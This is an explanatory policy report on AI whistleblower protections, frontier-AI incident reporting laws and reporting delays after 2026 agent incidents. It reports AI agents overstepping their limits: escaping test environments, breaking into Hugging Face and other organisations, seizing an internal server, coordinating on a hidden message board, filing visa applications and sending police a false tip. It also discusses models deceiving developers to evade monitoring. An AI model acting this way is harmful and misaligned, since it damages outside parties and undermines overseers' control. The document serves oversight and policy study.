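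The AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before this protection began. It lets people stay anonymous while they answer the Office's questions and follow their report's progress. Someone working in California can use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce the directive against an American employer.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

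The federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this wording is well tested because federal law has used it for government employees for decades. The bill's wording also sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a worker could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, and a worker who faced retaliation could get the job back with double back pay.

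Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A House proposal could replace state laws on frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor's office says this would include California's, but it is unclear what would happen to SB 53's section on employees.

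### The contractor's options

The table applies each set of rules to the contractor whose test result is missing from the system card.

| Rules | Do they protect a contractor? | Do they cover the missing result? | Who could act on the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and labour law | Probably not, though a court might treat a full-time, long-term contractor as an employee | Yes, if leaving it out makes the card materially misleading about catastrophic risk | The attorney general |
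| New York's labour law | Yes, if it governs the work | Yes, if the result shows a substantial and specific danger to the public | The public body that receives the report |
| The EU directive, through Article 87 | Yes, for work under an EU country's law | Yes, if leaving it out breaches the AI Act | The AI Office |
| US securities law | Partly: anyone can send the SEC a tip, but protection from retaliation is narrower | Only if investors may have been misled | The SEC |
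| The federal AI bill, if it passes | Yes, according to The Legal 500 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Congress or the Justice Department |

Sayidali and colleagues imply that only the defence bill version would add contractors, so the last row is less certain than it looks. For now, the California contractor's safest option may be to tell a covered employee on the developer's safety team. That employee could report the omission with legal protection, but the warning would depend on their courage and their trust in a result that the developer may have had good reason to discard.

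### What company policies promise

A developer can offer more protection than the law requires. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, scored eight companies on whether their contracts clearly leave staff free to report safety problems. According to AIWI, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that neither non-disclosure nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent such reports. OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had disclosed no such protection. Their scores don't prove that they would punish a whistleblower.

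OpenAI was then the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It published the policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. Anthropic had shared some details of its own policy and promised to publish the rest. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that the promise may not be legally binding, and that the company could use attorney–client privilege to hide its investigations, as Meta tried to hide its lawyers' advice on research. In late 2025 Transformer noted that reports went through the legal team, whose job is also to defend the company.

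Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and how the cases end. Overseers would learn more from these figures than from the wording of a policy, because a record of, say, 40 warnings and 12 resulting product changes would show that staff use the channel and that managers respond. Koch also co-wrote both *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* and the article on the federal bill, so these sources share a point of view and do not corroborate one another.

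Some companies have resisted. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Another company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

### Public warnings and reports an agency can use

The most prominent warning of 2026 came in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the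 dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Two of Anthropic's research leaders agreed with parts of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. Other employees therefore shared some of Coxon's concerns, though people who sign letters and post publicly may be more worried than their colleagues.

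A regulator could do little with the passages that journalists quoted from Coxon, because they concern motives and the chance of disaster, and an inspector can't check a motive. The invented contractor has less alarming news but gives an agency much more to work with: a model version, a test date, 200 records and a published document that leaves them out. The agency could ask the developer for the records and an explanation, and might have an answer within a week.

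Legislators can make better use of a general warning because they have to decide whether new rules are needed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that alarm grew after Coxon's resignation, while Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The summer's hacking incidents and executives' calls for a slower pace added to the pressure, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was due to him.

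Formal reports are probably more common than they seem. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to the bill text. The exemption protects those employees but also keeps outsiders from counting the reports. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year, which will be the first official figures on how often staff use the law.

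### Objections to protecting whistleblowers

Companies worry first about trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if protection covered too many people, far more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of serious risk need not reveal how a model works. If it does, federal law lets a person give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter, also separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions.

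Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A public warning that explains how to make a model help with a biological weapon could cause the harm it warns of. This is a good argument against unrestricted publication but not against confidential reports. The agency that receives those reports needs secure storage and staff who understand the material, because a leak could cause the same harm as publication.

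Employees can also be wrong. Debevoise tells companies that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the broader context, and advises sharing it with them where appropriate. The contractor might then learn that the test was faulty and that a better one found no danger. Suppose only one report in ten proves right and an official needs three days to check each. The agency would spend 30 working days to find one real hazard, which is a small effort if the hazard could kill more than 50 people. False alarms do more harm when the accusation is public, because the company suffers before anyone has checked it.

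Disputes over strategy are the hardest to handle, because someone who loses an argument about a product may sincerely describe the decision as a safety failure. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing staff, but they acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 might not have helped her, since concerns about child safety usually fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk unless the company has also broken a law.

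An agency can avoid judging a company's strategy by separating an employee's factual claims from the employee's conclusions. An official can verify a claim that the card leaves out a test, but whether to release the model is for the company's directors to decide, unless a law takes that decision away from them.

Even a justified complaint about retaliation can take years. Wilson and colleagues describe how federal investigators took nearly four years on a complaint from John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting whistleblowers move their cases to a federal court if officials have not decided within 180 days. After the death of another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees came forward. Each had seen hazards at the company without knowing about the others, so nobody had put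 their accounts together.

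## Incident reporting rules for frontier AI developers

An incident reporting law requires developers to report certain events to a public agency. The agency is responsible for combining these reports, so it can recognise a fault that each company has seen only once.

In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to report incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. The European Union has its own rules, and the US government began asking for reports in October 2026.

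### The rules compared

| Rules | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Reports are exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
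| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | At least trade secrets, under the state's general records law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027, by most accounts) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; police or a safety agency for imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Certain information is exempt from public records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
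| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
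| Super Intelligence Force statement | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Federal officials and the organisations harmed | Immediately | Not specified | None specified |
| Practices from NIST and two partner agencies | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, if they choose to | "Control incidents" and near misses | Affected parties, NIST and the National Security Agency | After any report that the law requires | The company chooses what to share | None |

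California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. California's penalty applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A young company with a powerful model and little revenue must therefore report an incident but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

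A report in California needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

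New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Its incident reporting rules differ from California's mainly in their 72-hour deadline, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July, but sources disagree on when it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists January 2028 as the start of developers' duties, while a timeline from the software vendor Carahsoft lists January 2027 for incident reporting and a year later for outside audits. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 also lists January 2027 as the law's effective date, so a developer would be unwise to plan for the later date.

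The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines by type of harm. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California does not require these updates or a final report. Meta declined to sign the code but must still report incidents under the Act.

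President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the Force declared that developers must report incidents immediately. It called notification and repair "not optional" but did not say what penalty a slow company would face, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published their voluntary practices.

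MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. A federal reporting requirement could reduce the information California receives, because SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the state's, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California.

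### What SB 53's definition leaves out

A definition of a reportable incident works as a filter before anyone writes a report. SB 53 counts four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, with the same high bar as in the law's whistleblower section, materialises and causes harm.
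- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before serious harm has occurred. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, California officials said that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It is easy to see why the first three clauses did not apply, since the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is more debatable, because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a materially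 higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges both points first, and if it decides that the clause does not apply, Cal OES receives no report to check.

In the earlier silence calculation, a narrow legal definition makes silence much weaker evidence against a hazard. Suppose a developer notices 60 of every 100 serious control failures and three of those 60 meet the definition. Even if it reports all three, the reporting rate *r* is 3%. An agency that started with a 10% estimate of a serious hazard and heard nothing could lower it only to 9.7%.

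An earlier California State Senate press release about the bill suggested a wider law, listing "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents without mentioning injury. But a narrow definition has advantages. Developers can tell fairly easily whether someone has died, and a small agency can handle a few grave cases. Lawmakers also had no agreed wording to borrow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The definition it used included near misses.

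NIST and its partners identify incidents by cause instead of harm. Their practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises, define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

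However, the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker prompted it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys by sending out customers' files, the event isn't primarily a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, who would fix the two faults differently. It matters much less to the customers, as an executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Ordinary cybersecurity rules may cover such an attack, so a regulator would need both cybersecurity and control incident reports to see how often agents cause damage.

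### A deadline that starts at discovery

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. If an agent injures somebody and nobody at the company finds out for three months, the company has not missed the deadline. A developer that searches its logs every day will discover more incidents, write more reports and give opponents more evidence than one that doesn't search them. This gives developers a reason not to look, similar to the incentive that discouraged research at Meta.

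A shorter reporting deadline does little to speed up reports when a developer is slow to notice an incident, because the deadline starts only on discovery. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia, and the company did not notice for 72 days, according to the TechRadar article. SB 53 would not have covered the tip because it injured nobody. If it had, Anthropic could have reported it to Cal OES as late as 87 days after the event. Illinois's 72-hour limit would have cut this to 75 days.

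Illinois improves on California in one respect. Its deadline runs from when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by debating whether the incident is certain, but it can still avoid learning the facts.

SB 53 only weakly requires developers to look for incidents. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but they write the framework themselves. The EU code is more specific and asks signatories to search sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases. These searches would find some harm to the public, but probably not an agent's unnoticed access to another company's server.

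Lawmakers could borrow from American health privacy rules, which treat an organisation as having discovered a data breach on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A similar rule for AI would penalise developers for failing to check their logs. Regulators would have to define reasonable monitoring. They could start with the NIST practices, which include monitoring the model, the software around it, its host computer and the network, with logs that agents can't alter.

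### A near miss at a water company

To see which overseers would hear of a near miss, suppose that in March 2027 a developer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model on a copy of a water company's control software. When the copy fails to load, the model finds a password that an engineer left in a file, logs into the real system in Illinois, and tries to change the chlorine dose. The water company's safety limit rejects the command. Three weeks later, the developer's staff find the episode in their logs.

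In California the developer has no duty to report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was negligible and the agent didn't deceive its developer. Cal OES might read about the event in the next summary of internal-use risk, but only if the developer thinks the event affects its assessment of that risk. New York's law covers the same four kinds of incident, so the developer wouldn't have to report there either. Illinois has a closer interest because the water company is there, but its law is substantively the same as California's, and the developer would probably conclude that no reporting deadline had begun.

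It is harder to predict whether EU rules would require a report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and this one led to none. The code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply, but lawyers could dispute whether one login is serious and whether the rules cover a model that the developer hasn't put on the European market. GovAI notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, so a cautious developer might report the water company incident to the AI Office too.

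Under the federal practices, this is a control incident rather than a near miss because the agent crossed its operator's boundary. The developer should tell the water company, then share the case with NIST's AI centre and the National Security Agency. The Force would expect to be told immediately. A company that followed both requests would inform several federal bodies, although the state reporting laws would not require it to inform any.

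If the agent had also deleted its log entries to hide the login, California's deception clause might apply. The developer would still have to decide that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, its report would be due 15 days after discovery, which would be 36 days after the agent tried to change the chlorine dose.

### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI's brief of 18 September 2026 makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

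1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it more reliable to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.
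7. Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the water company's case within the law. Tracing would help the victim, which might otherwise see an intruder without knowing whose agent it was, and preserved logs would let an investigator check the developer's explanation. GovAI's evidence for a gap is that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies involved and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A near-miss rule might not have revealed the incidents sooner, because a developer must notice an event before reporting it, and none of the seven recommendations explicitly requires monitoring.

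On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes this as a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more careful. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53, so the change may be one of emphasis.

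OpenAI's wording would cover what its agents did at Hugging Face and, because it includes the word "could", some near misses. But the definition would again exclude some incidents. For example, it would leave out an agent that sends police a false tip through a public form, because the agent bypasses no security and exposes no secrets. Whether it covered the water company's case would depend on whether the agent saw anything confidential, although most people would worry more about the chlorine.

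*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, focuses on making the current law, California's SB 53, work. According to the report, policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. *Trust but Verify* says that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that an early decision about how to sort incoming reports will have effects for years.

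This purpose is hard to reconcile with SB 53's definition. A law that mostly covers events that have already caused death or injury will produce little evidence while policymakers still have time to prevent such harm. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organisations with a stake in it. One writer is at Cal OES, another is at Anthropic, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

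### Objections and safe harbours

Wider reporting rules could flood an agency with reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 breaks some minor limit. It would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, which is more than a few officials could read. A tiered rule would make this manageable. Developers could report an event individually if an agent reached an outside system or disabled its own monitoring, and report everything else as monthly totals by type. If a total rose suddenly, the agency could ask for examples. The weakness is that developers would classify the events themselves, so the agency would need to inspect a sample.

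Legal exposure is a more serious problem, because it affects how honestly people write reports. A good report sets out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors want exactly this information. In the National Law Review article on the federal practices, lawyers already advise companies to put incident investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. Companies have a right to legal advice, but Meta's researchers found that lawyers' involvement could change a study's contents.

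A safe harbour is meant to remove companies' fear that reporting an incident will expose them to liability. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protecting companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can already report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

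Aviation's scheme protects individuals, but an AI safe harbour would protect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its terms matter. A law could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but still let them sue over the harm and prove it from logs and witnesses. If the law also shielded companies from liability for the harm, victims would lose compensation so that the agency could get information. The law could make protection depend on prompt detection, which would give companies a reason to look for incidents. Legal protection wouldn't prevent bad publicity, so a company that fears losing customers more than being sued may still not report.

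A leaked report on how an agent escaped its test environment might also help an attacker or enter a later model's training data. SB 53 restricts access to internal-use reports to staff who need them, and requires officials to consider security and trade secrets before sharing incident reports. But this secrecy keeps other developers from fixing the same fault. As a compromise, developers could file the details confidentially at once and publish a shorter account once the fault is fixed, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

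Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use this arrangement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that timely information must reach the right actors. However, sharing between competitors doesn't by itself inform boards or regulators.

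### Reports filed so far

The number of reports developers have filed in California is not public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports, but gives no count. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. New York's annual reports are to begin in 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki.

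Some notifications outside the state scheme are publicly known, such as OpenAI's to the EU and Anthropic's to the US government about the visa forms, but they are a small part of what happened. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026, according to the Mitiga executive, whose own tally exceeds 80. If California's first summary contains a very low number, the definition will be much of the reason.

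On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under laws older than SB 53, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He called the breach one of "80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim requires the breach to meet SB 53's definition. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has shared information with his office. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. If the case goes ahead, he can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the records.

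## How long the agent incidents of 2026 took to reach authorities

OpenAI took ten days from the start of its agents' attack on Hugging Face to say publicly that it was responsible, which was quick for 2026. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

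A reporting lag can have four parts. At first nobody notices the event. Then someone notices signs of it but doesn't know what they mean or whose agent is responsible. Once the developer knows, its staff decide what to do. Finally, somebody tells the victim, an authority or the public. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, affects only the time after the developer knows.

The table covers the main incidents. A dash marks an unknown date.

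| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Victim or authority heard | Public knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April–July | Late July | Probably by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic, once it searched its records |
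| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | — | US government, by October | October | Apparently Anthropic |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
| Meta's and Google's models in outside tests | Before late July | Late July | — | Meta by 26 August; Google by 19 September | The testing company, by its own account |
| Agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | — | Epoch AI saw it happen | By 16 November | Epoch AI |

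### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They repaired the damage, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The attack began four days later.

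OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen the behaviour while another was dealing with the damage. The responders believed a server had been compromised, so they fixed it.

OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a vulnerability on 6 July, one day after finding the compromise. Security teams are well practised at reporting flaws in other companies' software, but OpenAI seems to have had no comparable routine for reporting what its agents had done, even to its own leaders.

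A wider reporting law might have given authorities a warning before the attack. If the law had covered near misses and set a 72-hour deadline, a report on the 5 July compromise would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI learned of its role anyway. But the earlier report would probably have described an outage and a software flaw, because that is what OpenAI's leaders thought had happened. To prevent the attack, an official would have had to recognize what they had missed and order a halt within three days.

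OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend because the responders already knew that agents were behind the activity. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month or how many were harmless.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend, and that the company had told law enforcement. It didn't know which model was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The investigators then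 used an open model on Hugging Face's own servers to help them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to further activity on OpenAI's systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of the credentials during its response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and they established who was responsible by comparing their evidence.

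In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover what the agents did on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had found the attack days earlier. The police knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out, so they could not have learned of it sooner through a reporting duty on OpenAI.

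Incidents are harder to attribute when the company running an agent did not develop the model. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task involving a mathematics benchmark that belongs to the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for confidential information, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian article that relays an English-language press report. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff, who received 487 messages in three hours.

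Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently. Under a law that requires the developer to report incidents, the report would have to come from Google, which was not running the experiment and may not have known about it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone who deploys a model, for cases like this one.

### Incidents found only after someone searched

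On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. An announcement by OpenAI on 21 July had prompted Anthropic to check its records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). The breaches went back to April, so the oldest had gone unreported for three to four months, but Anthropic found and published them within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

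Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three breaches. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. If each breach took place in a single run, a reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing even one breach. Finding them required searching every run for a particular kind of behaviour, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have done that until July.

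The victims were a poor source of warnings. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, while Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reports that none had. Anthropic presumably learned this by contacting them, which is why the table lists them as informed by 30 July. Six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Either the July review missed it or it happened afterwards.

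Anthropic was slower to find two incidents that involved public authorities. In May and August, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer writes that the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, but the public learned of it four to five months after the first applications. The company took 72 days to notice the false tip and told the Philadelphia police about it in early October. The police criticised the delay, and a 72-hour reporting deadline could have cut a few days from the end of it.

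Some of the delay that looks like a failure to notice problems may have come after someone had noticed them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, repeated a question that the company had not answered in August. The office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing contractor saw anomalies, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If somebody saw a problem in May and did not act on it, a deadline that starts at discovery could have begun then.

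### Delay after the developer knew

The contractor was Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for the incidents in its tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. OpenAI's incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which started in OpenAI's own test environment.

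Irregular says the four cases were one issue and that it told all four developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the developers disclosed separately, with Google last, in September. By 26 August Meta had also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Irregular could connect the cases because it worked for all four companies, but the public learned of them one at a time and might have taken them for unrelated accidents.

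Legal deadlines can shorten a delay like Google's. If Google learned of the incident in late July, a 15-day limit would have brought a report to an agency by mid-August, about five weeks before the public disclosure, and a 72-hour limit would have brought one within days. Google may have told an authority privately. But the deadlines in force would probably not have applied in California, because the state's definition of an incident usually requires serious harm. Reports there are also confidential, so a faster one would have helped officials without necessarily informing the public sooner.

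Companies can have good reasons to wait before they publish. An IT executive interviewed by IT Brew called 70 days too long but accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness before describing it. That reason seems weak for the Irregular cases, since Lahav said the fix was very straightforward and the company had made it the same day. Waiting to identify and warn every victim would be a better reason, although it doesn't justify keeping a regulator uninformed in the meantime.

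OpenAI's agents reportedly reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly knew in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. These dates are unconfirmed. If they are right, a reporting deadline could have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found out, because the earlier delay was in detecting the event.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

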